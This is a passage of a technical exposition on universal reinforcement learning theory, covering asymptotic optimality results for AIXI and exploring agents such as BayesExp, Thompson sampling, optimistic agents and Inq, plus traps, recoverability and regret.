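Leike states the theorem for any computable discount function, any class that contains all computable environments, and any prior that gives each of them a positive weight. Under these conditions, there is an environment in the class and a step t₀ such that, with probability 1, the gap of the Bayes-optimal policy is exactly 1/2 at every step from t₀ onwards. This permanent gap rules out strong, weak and in-mean asymptotic optimality.

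The proof starts from an environment μ in which the left door gives a reward of 0.5 and the right door leads into a corridor that gives no reward and eventually returns the agent to the doors. If the agent enters at step t, the corridor lasts until only a fraction 1/t of the discount weight remaining at entry is left. Entering at step 100 therefore has a true value of at most 0.01, and entering at step 10,000 has a true value of at most 0.0001.

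Suppose the agent enters the corridor infinitely often. Its true value on those occasions goes to zero, and by on-policy convergence the value it expects approaches its true value, so that goes to zero too. But μ is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w(μ). At any time, the agent could take the left door forever, which is worth 0.5 if μ is the true environment, so the best value it can expect is never below w(μ)/2. This is a contradiction, so the agent enters the corridor only finitely many times.

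Now let t₀ be a step after the agent's last return, and change the environment so that the right door gives a reward of 1 at every step from t₀ onwards. The two environments differ only in what is behind a door the agent no longer opens, so its history is the same in both, and it keeps taking 0.5 when it could get 1. The changed environment is computable even though AIXI is not, because a program for the environment only has to store t₀.

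This proof relies mainly on AIXI's on-policy convergence, the best guarantee it inherits from its predictor. An agent that reliably learns the value of its own policy cannot keep choosing detours that it has learned are worth almost nothing. Leike reports that Orseau calls this result the "good enough effect". At some point, the agent's current strategy is good enough that the expected payoff of further exploration doesn't justify it.

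### Why no universal prior escapes

The dogmatic prior also keeps an agent from taking a better action, but to construct it, one chooses a policy first and then picks a universal machine to enforce that policy. Someone who objects to the example can choose another machine.

In Orseau's theorem, the environment is chosen after the prior is fixed, so a better machine does not solve the problem. An agent whose prior gives more weight to late changes keeps checking the corridor for longer, perhaps well past the first agent's t₀, and would then find the reward the first agent missed. But it also makes a last visit to the corridor, and it misses any change after that. Each prior has infinitely many such environments, because the change can happen at t₀ or any later step.

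However, the theorem implies much less about any particular agent. For example, it doesn't show that an AIXI with a reasonable machine fails at slot machines or chess. The environments in its proof give the agent ordinary evidence for a long time and then change somewhere the agent has stopped exploring. Describing one takes about as many bits as describing μ and t₀ together, so the agent gives most of them very little weight.

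### Agents without a prior

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that, under any computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. The result covers uncomputable policies and those that use no prior, so replacing Bayesian reasoning with another deterministic method would not achieve strong asymptotic optimality in this class.

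The empty environment, where the left door gives 0.5 and the right door gives 0, illustrates the proof. With γ = 0.9, the next three steps hold 27.1 per cent of the discount weight. An agent about to open the right door three times in a row therefore has a value of at most about 0.36, while the optimal value is 0.5. For the gap between its value and the optimal value to go to zero, the agent can open the right door three times in a row only finitely often. Let T be a step after the last time it does so.

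Another environment is identical except that, after step T, the third opening of the right door in a row gives a reward of 1, as does every later opening. The agent never opens the right door three times in a row after T, so it never unlocks this reward and its value stays at or below 0.5. Opening the right door from the current step on would be worth 0.81. For other discount functions, Lattimore and Hutter use the shortest run of steps that holds more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight. The gap in value is then at least 1/4 at every step after T.

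So a deterministic agent has to stop making long tests to be strongly optimal in one environment, but stopping makes it fail in another. In a deterministic environment, the agent's expected gap equals its actual gap, so it can't be strongly optimal in mean either.

Leike stresses that the argument applies only to deterministic policies. Value is an expectation over the agent's future choices as well as over percepts, so a one per cent chance of starting a test lowers the value by only about a hundredth as much as a test that is certain to start. An agent that randomizes can let the chance shrink towards zero and still test infinitely often. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments*, later found a policy that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, provided the effective horizon is bounded.

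### Discounting and the weak form

The weak form lets an agent explore for ever, as long as the share of its time spent exploring tends to zero. Lattimore and Hutter proved two negative results about it, one of which resembles Putnam's argument about computable predictors. For any computable deterministic policy, there is a computable environment that runs the policy and gives a reward of 1 for any action the policy would not take and 0 otherwise, so the policy's gap there is 1 at every step.

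Lattimore and Hutter don't find this result very troubling, because the environment is about as complex as the policy and is designed to defeat it. They think the world is not generally like that, although an environment that contains another learning agent might be. AIXI isn't affected because it is uncomputable.

Their other result, about the discount function, does affect uncomputable agents. Let γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)), so that the weight remaining at step t is 1/t. Half of this weight falls on the next t steps and half on all later steps. At step 1,000, for example, an agent gives the next 1,000 steps as much total weight as everything after them.

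Suppose that the left door gives 0.5 and the right door 0.25, and that the right door may hide a reward of 1, which an agent unlocks by opening that door at every step from some step t to step 2t. If the reward exists, pursuing it is worth ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 1 = 0.625. To find out whether it exists, the agent must spend as many steps on a test as it has already taken. If it runs infinitely many tests and there is no hidden reward, each test makes up half of all its steps by the time the test ends. The average gap between the optimal value and the agent's value is then above 1/64, so the average doesn't go to zero. If the agent runs only finitely many tests, it misses any reward that becomes available after the last one, and its gap is at least 1/8 at every step from then on. No deterministic agent, computable or not, can therefore bring its average gap to zero in all of these environments.

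In the earlier examples, a single short try was enough, and patience made the agent more willing to explore. But a patient agent also has more to gain from rewards that take a long time to reach, and it is suboptimal if it misses them. It therefore needs longer tests, and if its effective horizon grows in proportion to its age, the length of those tests must too.

A constant horizon removes this difficulty. A 44-step test takes 4.4 per cent of the first 1,000 steps and 0.0044 per cent of the first million, so the agent can repeat it for ever while losing negligible reward on average. Lattimore and Hutter proved that some agent, again an uncomputable one, is weakly asymptotically optimal under geometric discounting in all deterministic computable environments.

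Leike's thesis gives the general condition, which Lattimore proved in 2013. If for some ε the effective horizon doesn't grow more slowly than the agent's age, no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal. For ε = 0.01, three discount functions compare as follows:

| Discount weight γₜ | Effective horizon at step 1,000 | Effective horizon at step 1,000,000 | Weak form for deterministic agents |
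|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9^t | 44 | 44 | Attainable |
| e^(−√t)/√t | About 310 | About 9,200 | Attainable |
| 1/t² | About 99,000 | About 99 million | Impossible |

With the discount weights e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon grows without limit, but as a fraction of the agent's age it falls from about 31 per cent at step 1,000 to under 1 per cent at step 1,000,000. An agent can thus become more far-sighted as it ages and still have time to explore. An agent that randomizes can achieve asymptotic optimality in mean under every discount function.

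Dropping discounting does not avoid the choice either. Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure uses no discounting and instead includes only environments whose total reward is at most 1. Lattimore and Hutter observe that in this setting their positive theorem fails, while all their negative theorems still hold.

### Correct by the agent's own weights

In the example of the door that starts to give reward later, the agent at step 1,000,000 assigns a probability of about 0.0092 to the door having started to give reward since step 107. If it has, opening it raises the agent's value by 0.5, for an expected gain of 0.0046. If it hasn't, the agent loses 0.05, for an expected loss of 0.0495. The expected loss is larger, so the agent is right to leave the door shut. Orseau's later paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), likewise argues that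 AIXI can be suboptimal in a certain sense but that its behaviour is "still the most rational one".

The agent assigns a probability of nearly 1 per cent to the possibility that its policy forgoes half of the available value for ever. It still follows that policy because its planner maximizes average value across environments, and a large loss in an unlikely environment can lower that average less than a small loss in a likely one.

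Asymptotic optimality doesn't allow this exchange, because the gap has to close in every environment of the class, including those to which the agent gives a weight of one in a billion. An agent that kept trying the right door at steps 128, 256, 512 and so on would meet the weak form of asymptotic optimality in every environment of the example, because it would eventually find any reward there was, and failed tries would become too rare to affect the average. But under the weights above, each of those tries gives up at least 25 times as much reward as it can be expected to gain, and from step 256 onwards the ratio roughly doubles with every try.

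Whether this counts against AIXI depends on whether its weights represent considered beliefs about when doors start to give reward. If they do, AIXI has no reason to give up reward to explore possibilities it assigns low probability, and asymptotic optimality is too demanding. Lattimore and Hutter list this among the possible responses, which would require a criterion weaker than even weak asymptotic optimality. But AIXI's weights come from program lengths on a machine that somebody chose, and the argument for asymptotic optimality was that it doesn't depend on that choice.

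Improving the planner would not help in either case, because over the class of all computable environments no policy is both Bayes-optimal and asymptotically optimal, whatever the prior. An asymptotically optimal agent must sometimes take an action that it expects, by its own weights over environments, to reduce its total reward.

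## Agents that explore enough to become asymptotically optimal

Lattimore and Hutter built a weakly optimal agent for deterministic computable environments. It keeps a list of environments and acts as if the first one that fits its history were the true one, but occasionally takes a burst of random actions. Each burst must last a whole effective horizon, because single random actions would miss a reward that requires, for example, opening a door three times in a row. These actions are chosen without using what the agent already knows, whereas later agents use their posterior weights to decide when to explore and what to try.

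### Knowledge-seeking agents

A knowledge-seeking agent has the same kind of predictor and planner as AIXI, but it maximizes knowledge instead of reward. The information-seeking version, which Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter introduced in 2013, measures uncertainty by the entropy of the posterior weights, Σ w(ν) log₂(1/w(ν)). The entropy is zero when one environment has all the weight. The information gain from a series of percepts is the entropy before them minus the entropy after, and the agent follows the plan with the highest expected gain over a finite horizon.

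With weights of 0.4 for the rich environment and 0.6 for the empty one, the entropy is 0.971 bits. Opening the right door reveals which environment the agent is in and so gains all 0.971 bits, while opening the left door reveals nothing. The information-seeking agent therefore opens the right door immediately. After that it has nothing left to learn, so it has no preference between the doors, even if only one gives a high reward.

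The expected gain of a plan also equals the average relative entropy between each environment's forecasts and the mixture's forecasts under that plan, weighted by the posterior. A plan is therefore informative when plausible environments give different forecasts of its results. If the prior has finite entropy, the expected gains over the agent's whole life add up to at most that entropy, so the gain from the best available plan, and therefore from every other plan, must shrink towards zero. Eventually, the mixture's forecasts must be nearly correct for all plans within the horizon, including those the agent never follows.

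Orseau's earlier entropy-seeking agent, from 2011, looks for percepts with low probability under the mixture. In deterministic environments this is equivalent to seeking information, since the agent can only be unsure of the next percept if it is unsure which environment it is in. The two goals can differ in random environments. Suppose a third door reveals a screen with eight bits that are random in every environment. Each pattern has a probability of 1/256, so the entropy-seeking agent counts 8 bits every time it looks, compared with 0.971 bits, once, for the right door. It therefore watches the screen forever and learns nothing, whereas the information-seeking agent assigns the screen a gain of zero.

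Leike gives an example with two candidate environments in which entropy-seeking fails even without random percepts, because the environment may end. One action yields a percept with probability 0.1, and that percept identifies the environment. The other yields a percept with probability 0.5, but that percept is the same in both environments. The first action has an entropy-seeking value of 0.432 and the second has 0.5, so the agent prefers the second, which gives it no information about which environment it is in.

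According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of deterministic computable environments. This does not conflict with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal for reward, because the agents' value is knowledge, not reward.

### BayesExp

BayesExp, from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis, alternates between seeking information and seeking reward. It uses a series of thresholds εₜ that shrink towards zero. At step t it works as follows:

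1. It calculates the highest information gain it can expect within the effective horizon for εₜ.
2. If this gain is above εₜ, it follows the information-seeking policy for that entire horizon.
3. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action for one step.

In the example of a door that may start to give reward later, the Bayes-optimal agent gave up after a failure at step 107. Suppose BayesExp has the same history and uses the exploration threshold εₜ = t^(−1/4). Finding out whether the door has started would provide about 0.075 bits of information. The threshold falls below that at about step 32,000, so the agent explores again by then. Later failures don't stop it from exploring again, because after each one the available information approaches some positive number if the agent waits, while the threshold falls towards zero.

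The agent must not explore too often, and the finite entropy of the prior takes care of that. Suppose the prior has an entropy of 10 bits. Each exploration phase up to step t has an expected gain of more than εₜ, so the expected number of phases, calculated under the mixture, is below 10/εₜ. With γ = 0.9, this gives the following limits:

| Step t | Threshold εₜ | Phases, at most | Steps per phase, at most | Share of time spent exploring, at most |
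|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 22 | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 316 | 33 | 1% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 44 | 0.04% |

The expected number can be up to 1/w(μ) times as large in the true environment μ, but this factor is constant, so the share still goes to zero.

Leike states Lattimore's theorem for any countable class of environments, including stochastic ones. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon never shrinks and H/εₜ grows more slowly than the agent's age t, where H is the effective horizon for the threshold εₜ. Suitable thresholds exist whenever the effective horizon grows more slowly than t. This condition excludes the discount function γₜ = 1/t².

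### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed his sampling method in 1933 for choosing between treatments of unknown quality. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun suggested it for general reinforcement learning in 2010, but their convergence proof needed a finite class of environments and strong assumptions about the posterior. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues removed these restrictions in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016). Their agent draws an environment at random from the posterior, follows that environment's optimal policy for an effective horizon, and then draws again. As before, the horizon is defined by a threshold εₜ that shrinks to zero.

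AIXI picks the policy that does best on average across environments, whereas Thompson sampling draws one environment at random and follows the best policy for it. In the two-door example, Thompson sampling draws the rich environment with probability 0.4 and opens the right door. If it draws the empty environment, it opens the left door and learns nothing, but it may still open the right door after the next draw. After ten draws, the probability that it has never opened the right door is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

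The same mechanism works in general. When the agent draws an environment that predicts more reward than μ can provide, it receives less than predicted, and that environment loses posterior weight. If it draws one that predicts too little, it may learn nothing, because that environment and μ may make the same predictions for the actions the agent takes. But μ keeps a positive posterior weight, so the agent continues to draw μ or environments with equally good policies. It then receives more reward than the pessimistic environments predicted, and they lose weight too.

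In random environments, chance can hide these differences, so Leike and colleagues give a different proof. It starts by applying on-policy convergence to the agent's own randomized policy. Eventually, the environments that hold nearly all the posterior weight give nearly the same forecasts under this policy.

If an environment has a posterior weight of at least w, the agent draws it twice in a row with probability at least w². Two draws cover the next effective horizon, even if that horizon starts partway between them. So if two environments' forecasts differ by d under the drawn environment's optimal policy, they differ by at least w²d under the agent's actual policy. With w = 0.1, forecasts that agree to within 0.0001 under the agent's policy must agree to within 0.01 under that optimal policy.

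Now let ρ be the environment the agent has drawn, π(ρ) its optimal policy, and π* an optimal policy for μ. Then, with high probability,

V(π*, μ, h) ≈ V(π*, ρ, h) ≤ V(π(ρ), ρ, h) ≈ V(π(ρ), μ, h)

so the policy the agent follows is nearly as good as π*. The first approximation, which the corresponding argument for AIXI lacked, holds here because Thompson sampling follows π* whenever it draws μ.

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments, any discount function, and any prior that gives each environment a positive weight, including a dogmatic one. In the slot-machine example, the punishing environment has 99 per cent of the weight, so Thompson sampling draws some other environment about once in a hundred times. Eventually it draws one in which the right arm is better and pulls that arm, and the reward of 0.9 rules out the punishing environment.

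The posterior concentrates on environments that are indistinguishable from the true environment μ under the policies the agent follows. The optimal policies for these environments are nearly optimal in μ, so the agent does not need to identify μ.

Leike and colleagues give an example showing that Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. The left door gives a reward of 0.5. The agent considers it possible that, from some unknown step onwards, opening the right door twice in a row unlocks a reward of 1, but this never happens. Because the agent keeps drawing environments in which the reward exists, it tests the right door infinitely often. After the first opening it would do better to turn back, but it is committed to the policy it has drawn. With γ = 0.9, turning back is worth 0.45 and going on is worth at most 0.405, so the gap is at least 0.045 in the middle of every test, however rare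 the tests become. Leike and colleagues expect that drawing a new environment at every step would give strong optimality under strong assumptions about discounting, but this would be very inefficient in practice.

Thompson sampling can do well or badly when judged by expected reward under the agent's own prior. AIXI's class contains the universal mixture ξ, so the prior can give ξ a weight of 0.999, which never changes. The agent then draws ξ, and acts like AIXI, 999 times in a thousand. Thompson sampling does badly on a slot machine with 101 arms, where the first always pays 0.95, one of the other hundred pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the prior gives each of the hundred arms an equal chance of being the best. A Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first arm forever and gets only 0.05 less per pull than the best arm pays. Thompson sampling tries, on average, about 50 arms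 that pay nothing before it finds the best one.

An additional arm could give no reward but display the number of the best arm. With γ = 0.99, using it once would be worth 0.99 to a Bayes-optimal agent, more than the 0.95 from the first arm. Thompson sampling would never use it, because the optimal policy in every environment chooses the best arm immediately. *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* discusses a weakness of this kind, which Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári had pointed out in 2017. In some problems the most efficient way to learn is to take an action known to be suboptimal, and both Thompson sampling and optimistic agents avoid such actions. BayesExp would use the display, but it also explores parts of the environment that it already knows give little reward.

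### Optimistic agents

An optimistic agent picks the most favourable environment consistent with its history and follows the optimal policy for it. In the two-door example, the optimal value is 1 in the rich environment and 0.5 in the empty one, so the agent opens the right door first whatever the weights are. If it gets no reward, it rules out the rich environment and stays with the left door.

When the class is finite and deterministic, the agent never rules out the true environment μ, so the favourite's optimal value is always at least as high as μ's. The agent therefore does as well as possible unless a percept contradicts the favourite, in which case the agent removes it. With ten environments, this can happen at most nine times. At γ = 0.9, the agent's value can be more than 0.01 below the optimum only during the 44 steps before each contradiction, or at most 396 steps in total. None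 of the other agents discussed here has such a concrete limit, though this one is largely due to the small class.

Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, proved asymptotic optimality for finite classes of environments and for compact ones, meaning infinite classes that finitely many environments can approximate to any desired accuracy. For the deterministic case, they also gave an error bound of this type.

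The same rule fails in some infinite classes. Suppose the right door could start giving a reward of 1 at any step, but never does. At every step, there is still an environment in which the rewards start now, so the agent opens the right door. It gets nothing, rules out that environment, and does the same at the next step. It never earns any reward, although the left door would give 0.5 each time.

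### Inquisitive exploration

Cohen and colleagues call their strongly optimal agent Inq, for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Like BayesExp, it combines the Bayes-optimal policy with a search for information, but at every step it decides at random whether to explore.

Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, each planned to maximize the expected information gain over m steps. It also considers continuing any expedition that it could have started up to m − 1 steps earlier. Each of these options has the probability

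min(1/(m²(m + 1)), η · G)

where G is the expected information gain of the whole expedition, calculated from its starting point, and η is a constant. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action. The first term keeps the sum of the probabilities at or below 1, and the second makes exploration less likely when there is less to learn.

Because Inq decides again at each step, it can abandon an expedition halfway. This avoids the problem with Thompson sampling, whose value drops whenever it commits to a long test, but it also makes long expeditions extremely rare. The probability that Inq completes a given ten-step expedition by choosing to continue at every step is at most (1/1,100)¹⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻³¹.

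The proof again relies on there being only a finite amount of information to gain. Cohen and colleagues use prior weights that fall slightly faster than 2^(−K), which makes the entropy finite. If the probability of some expedition exceeded a fixed positive level infinitely often, Inq would complete informative expeditions infinitely often and its expected information gain would be infinite, which the finite entropy rules out. So every exploration probability goes to zero, and Inq acts more and more like the Bayes-optimal agent. The information available from m-step plans also goes to zero for each m, so the mixture's forecasts become accurate for every such plan. If the effective horizon is bounded, some fixed m covers nearly all of the value, and the Bayes-optimal policy is then nearly optimal in μ.

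The argument needs the bounded horizon because the forecasts eventually become accurate for each fixed number of steps, but an agent whose horizon keeps growing may always need forecasts further ahead than it has learned to make. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. Inq is also uncomputable. Cohen and colleagues note that a simple change to Lattimore and Hutter's argument rules out computable policies that randomize, as well as deterministic ones. For smaller classes of environments, such as finite ones, Inq can be computable.

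### The gridworld experiments

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) ran the first experiments on AIXI's variants, using the program *AIXIjs* (2017). The agents moved through a grid maze, usually 10 by 10 tiles, and could observe only which of the four adjacent tiles were walls. They lost 1 point for an ordinary move and 10 for bumping into a wall. One tile, which looked like any other empty tile, held a dispenser that gave 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step.

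Each agent used one of two models. In the first, the agent knew the maze and was unsure only where the dispenser was, so a 10-by-10 grid gave 100 hypotheses with equal prior weights. In the second, the agent had separate beliefs about each tile and had to learn the maze's layout as well. To plan, the agents sampled 600 possible futures, looking six steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.99. Aslanides and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs.

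The Bayes-optimal agent did much better with the second model. With the first, it became certain of the dispenser's location as soon as it found the dispenser. With the second, it had more to learn, so it explored more of the maze and was less likely to get stuck. But it effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps with either model. In one example on a 20-by-20 grid, it settled for an inferior dispenser and never found the better one.

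The knowledge-seeking agents behaved as the theory predicts. With the first model, once the agents had found the dispenser, its random payouts were the only remaining source of entropy, so the entropy-seeking agents stayed there. The information-seeking agent had nothing left to learn, so it wandered at random. With the second model, the information-seeking agent explored much more than the entropy-seeking agents. In one run it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had seen more than 90 per cent of the maze by step 440.

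Thompson sampling did worse than the Bayes-optimal agent, even though only Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in general environments. After each draw, it went to the tile where the drawn environment placed the dispenser and waited, which is a slow way to search. If that tile was more than six steps away, it was beyond the planning horizon and the agent did nothing useful. The gap narrowed when both agents could plan ten steps ahead and had 100 milliseconds per action, because planning with one environment takes less computation than planning with the whole mixture.

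These results are consistent with the theorem. With a discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon for ε = 0.01 is 459 steps, but the agents planned only six steps ahead. The theorem also concerns behavior in the limit, and the mazes belong to a small class in which the Bayes-optimal agent has good reasons to keep moving until it finds a dispenser.

Cohen and colleagues repeated the test with Inq in 2019, using the same discount factor, number of samples and planning horizon. On 10-by-10 grids, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling performed about equally well. On 20-by-20 grids, Inq performed similarly to BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling, which often sampled environments where the dispenser was beyond the planning horizon and then moved at random. Inq and BayesExp always had an incentive to visit new tiles.

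### The same forecasts, different actions

Both experimental papers call Thompson sampling weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike and colleagues proved that it is asymptotically optimal in mean. This does not imply weak asymptotic optimality, which they left as an open question.

| Agent | What makes it explore | Optimality | Environments and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | Bursts of random actions | Weak | Deterministic and computable; geometric discounting |
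| Information-seeking agent | Expected information gain alone | None for reward; learns to predict the results of all policies | Computable, including random ones |
| BayesExp | Expected information gain above a shrinking threshold | Weak | Any countable class; horizon grows more slowly than age |
| Thompson sampling | Random draws from the posterior | In mean | Any countable class; any discount function |
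| Optimistic agent | The most favourable surviving environment | Asymptotic; strong for finite deterministic classes | Finite or compact classes |
| Inq | Random choice, with probabilities that depend on expected information gain | Strong | All computable environments; bounded horizon |

BayesExp, Thompson sampling, Inq and the information-seeking agent all keep the same kind of Bayesian predictor as AIXI. In a deterministic class, the optimistic agent needs only the list of environments whose posterior weight is above zero. The agents differ in how they choose actions.

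In the two-door example with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, an impatient Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.3 always opens the left door. The information-seeking and optimistic agents open the right door at the first step. BayesExp, with the thresholds used above, opens it at the second step, when the threshold has fallen to 0.84. Thompson sampling opens it with probability 0.4 at the first draw, and Inq, with η = 1, opens it with probability at least ½ at the first step. Yet in every case, the mixture before the first action assigns probability 0.4 to a reward of 1 behind the right door.

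## Traps, recovery and the cost of exploring

In some classes of environments, a Bayes-optimal agent becomes asymptotically optimal without any extra reason to explore. Hutter showed in 2002 that this happens if some sequence of policies has a value that converges to the best possible value in every environment of the class. He called such policies self-optimizing.

### The self-optimizing theorem

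For a history h, write Δ(π, ν) for the gap between the best possible value in ν and the value of π there, and w(ν | h) for the posterior weight of ν. Let π be the Bayes-optimal policy and σ the policy that the sequence supplies for the present step. Then

w(μ | h) · Δ(π, μ) ≤ Σ w(ν | h) · Δ(π, ν) ≤ Σ w(ν | h) · Δ(σ, ν)

The first inequality holds because the left-hand side is one term of a sum of nonnegative terms. The second holds because no policy has a higher average value under the posterior weights than π, so none has a smaller average gap. If σ's gap goes to zero in every environment, the right-hand side goes to zero. With probability 1, the posterior weight of the true environment μ does not go to zero, so π's gap in μ must go to zero. For example, if μ has a posterior weight of 0.1 and σ has an average gap of 0.001, π's gap in μ is at most 0.01.

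Leike reports that this theorem has caused great confusion because Hutter's 2005 book is not explicit about which history h is. All the gaps in the proof are measured from the same history, so a conclusion about AIXI requires policies that do well from the histories AIXI produces. The strong asymptotic optimality of Inq, for instance, does not imply that of AIXI, although it may seem to, because Inq's gap closes along histories in which Inq has done the exploring, not along those AIXI produces.

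In the two-door example, suppose the agent has opened only the left door. With γ = 0.9, a policy that now tries the right door falls 0.05 short of optimal in the empty environment, and one that puts it off falls at least 0.05 short in the rich one. No policy's gap goes to zero in both, so the theorem does not apply. With γₜ = 1/t², the loss from trying the right door once shrinks towards zero as t grows, so some policy's gap does go to zero in both environments and the theorem applies. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore cannot keep opening the left door in the rich environment, because its gap would stay at 0.5.

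### Ergodic Markov decision processes

Hutter's main application is to ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states. He calls a process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1.

To apply the theorem, he needs a policy that does well from any history, and he gets one by ignoring the history. The policy acts at random for a while and counts how often each action leads from one state to another. It then does what would be optimal if those frequencies were the true probabilities. Random actions explore slowly, but they do reach every state. If there are five states and two actions, and every possible transition has probability at least ½, random actions lead from any state to any other within four steps with probability at least (½ × ½)⁴, or 1/256. The error in the estimated probabilities shrinks as one over the square root of the number of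 random steps. If the effective horizon grows without limit, the random phase can get longer and longer while taking up a vanishing share of the discount weight.

The Bayes-optimal agent doesn't have to follow this wasteful policy, because the theorem only requires that such a policy exists. For an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps and no discounting, Hutter makes the random phase about m^(2/3) steps long, or 10,000 steps when m is a million. The policy's average reward per step is then within a constant times m^(−1/3) of the best possible. In a finite class of environments, the same bound holds for the Bayes-optimal agent with a larger constant.

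Geometric discounting fails the condition because a random phase of a given length always takes the same share of the remaining weight. The discount function γₜ = 1/t² satisfies it, but under this function no deterministic agent is even weakly optimal in all computable environments. The results differ because exploring a finite ergodic process to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of steps, whereas a computable environment can put a reward behind a test as long as the agent's whole past.

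### Traps and recoverability

The class of all computable environments also contains traps, which are low-reward parts of an environment that the agent cannot leave. In the version of the two-door example where the right door locks behind the agent, the room behind that door is a trap in the empty environment.

No policy does well from the corridor in both environments. Let q be the share of the remaining discount weight that a policy can expect to spend behind the right door. A policy has the same q in both environments because they look alike until the door opens. Its gap is 0.5 × (1 − q) in the rich environment and 0.5 × q in the empty one. The gaps add to 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more, at every step and under every discount function. The condition of the self-optimizing theorem therefore fails. For the full class, the theorem does not apply to AIXI, and Orseau's result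 shows that the theorem's conclusion is also false there.

Leike and colleagues define the opposite of a trap-filled environment. An environment ν is recoverable if

sup over π of | E*(V*(ν, h)) − E^π(V*(ν, h)) | → 0

as the history h gets longer. V*(ν, h) is the best value still attainable after h. E* is the expectation when an optimal policy has produced h, and E^π the expectation when π has. The definition imagines an agent that behaves as badly as possible for t − 1 steps and then switches to the optimal policy, and it requires the lasting damage to vanish as t grows. With the locking door, the empty environment is not recoverable, since the difference stays at 0.5. The rich environment is recoverable, because an agent that has wasted its time at the left door can still open the right one.

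Whether an agent can recover from a mistake depends on the discounting as well as the environment. Suppose recovery takes ten steps without reward. With γ = 0.9, those ten steps hold 65 per cent of the remaining discount weight, so the mistake does equal harm whenever it happens. With γₜ = e^(−√t)/√t, they hold about 15 per cent at step 1,000 and 0.5 per cent at step 1,000,000. The optimal policy has more time to recover when the horizon grows.

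### Regret

The regret of a policy after m steps is the expected total reward of the best policy for μ over those steps, minus the policy's own expected total reward. Rewards are not discounted. Regret compares the agent with a policy that acted well from the start, whereas asymptotic optimality compares the agent only with what is still attainable. Regret is sublinear if regret per step goes to zero.

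With traps, no policy can guarantee this. If p is the probability that an agent ever opens the locking door, its regret per step approaches 0.5 × p in the empty environment and 0.5 × (1 − p) in the rich one, so the limit is at least 0.25 in one of them. Even an agent that knows μ can have linear regret if it discounts future rewards heavily. Suppose it can take a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, or 0.5 at every step. With γ = 0.3, the single reward is worth 0.7 and the steady one 0.5, so the optimal policy takes the single reward, enters the trap and loses 0.5 per step from then on.

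Leike and colleagues proved that any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret in recoverable environments if the discount weights are all positive and never increase, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Without these conditions, an agent could act badly at steps that carry little or no weight, or spend a constant fraction of its time testing.

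Recoverability ensures that the agent's early mistakes eventually stop mattering, so that the best value still attainable is close to what the best policy would have had. Asymptotic optimality ensures that the agent attains it. What remains is to get from discounted values to plain sums. If the agent's expected discounted shortfall is below ε at every step from t₀ on, its regret after m steps is at most

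t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H · (1 + ε)/(1 − ε)

where H is the effective horizon for ε at step m. Take ε = 0.01, t₀ = 1,000 and a million steps, with the discount weights e^(−√t)/√t. H is then about 9,200 and the regret is at most about 20,400, or 2 per cent of the number of steps. As m grows, the bound per step approaches ε, and ε can be as small as we like.

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it may explore too little even when mistakes can be undone. The original two doors do not lock, so the environment is recoverable, but the impatient Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.3 never opens the right one and loses 0.5 per step in the rich environment.

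### Thompson sampling at the locking door

Suppose two agents face the locking door, and both assign weight 0.4 to the rich environment and 0.6 to the empty one. The Bayes-optimal agent opens the left door forever. The Thompson sampling agent opens the right door as soon as it draws the rich environment. This eventually happens with probability 1, because opening the left door never changes the weights.

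| Agent | Eventual value, rich | Eventual value, empty | Average under the prior | Eventual gap, rich | Eventual gap, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Thompson sampling | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in both environments. In the empty one it has lost all future reward, but no policy could earn any from that position, so its gap from the optimal value is zero. The Bayes-optimal agent never suffers this loss and has a higher average value under their shared prior, but it is not asymptotically optimal because a gap remains in the rich environment.

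Leike and colleagues therefore say that asymptotic optimality should be treated with caution. It gives the agent no reason to avoid traps and even requires the agent to explore them, because any of them might hide a large reward. Leike and colleagues put the point informally in 2017: "either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

### Agents that try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) turned this remark into a theorem about agents that are asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. They assume that no course of action in the true environment has a value that comes arbitrarily close to 1 over time (the No Heaven Assumption). Rewards of 1 can still occur infinitely often, as long as they do not fill nearly the whole effective horizon.

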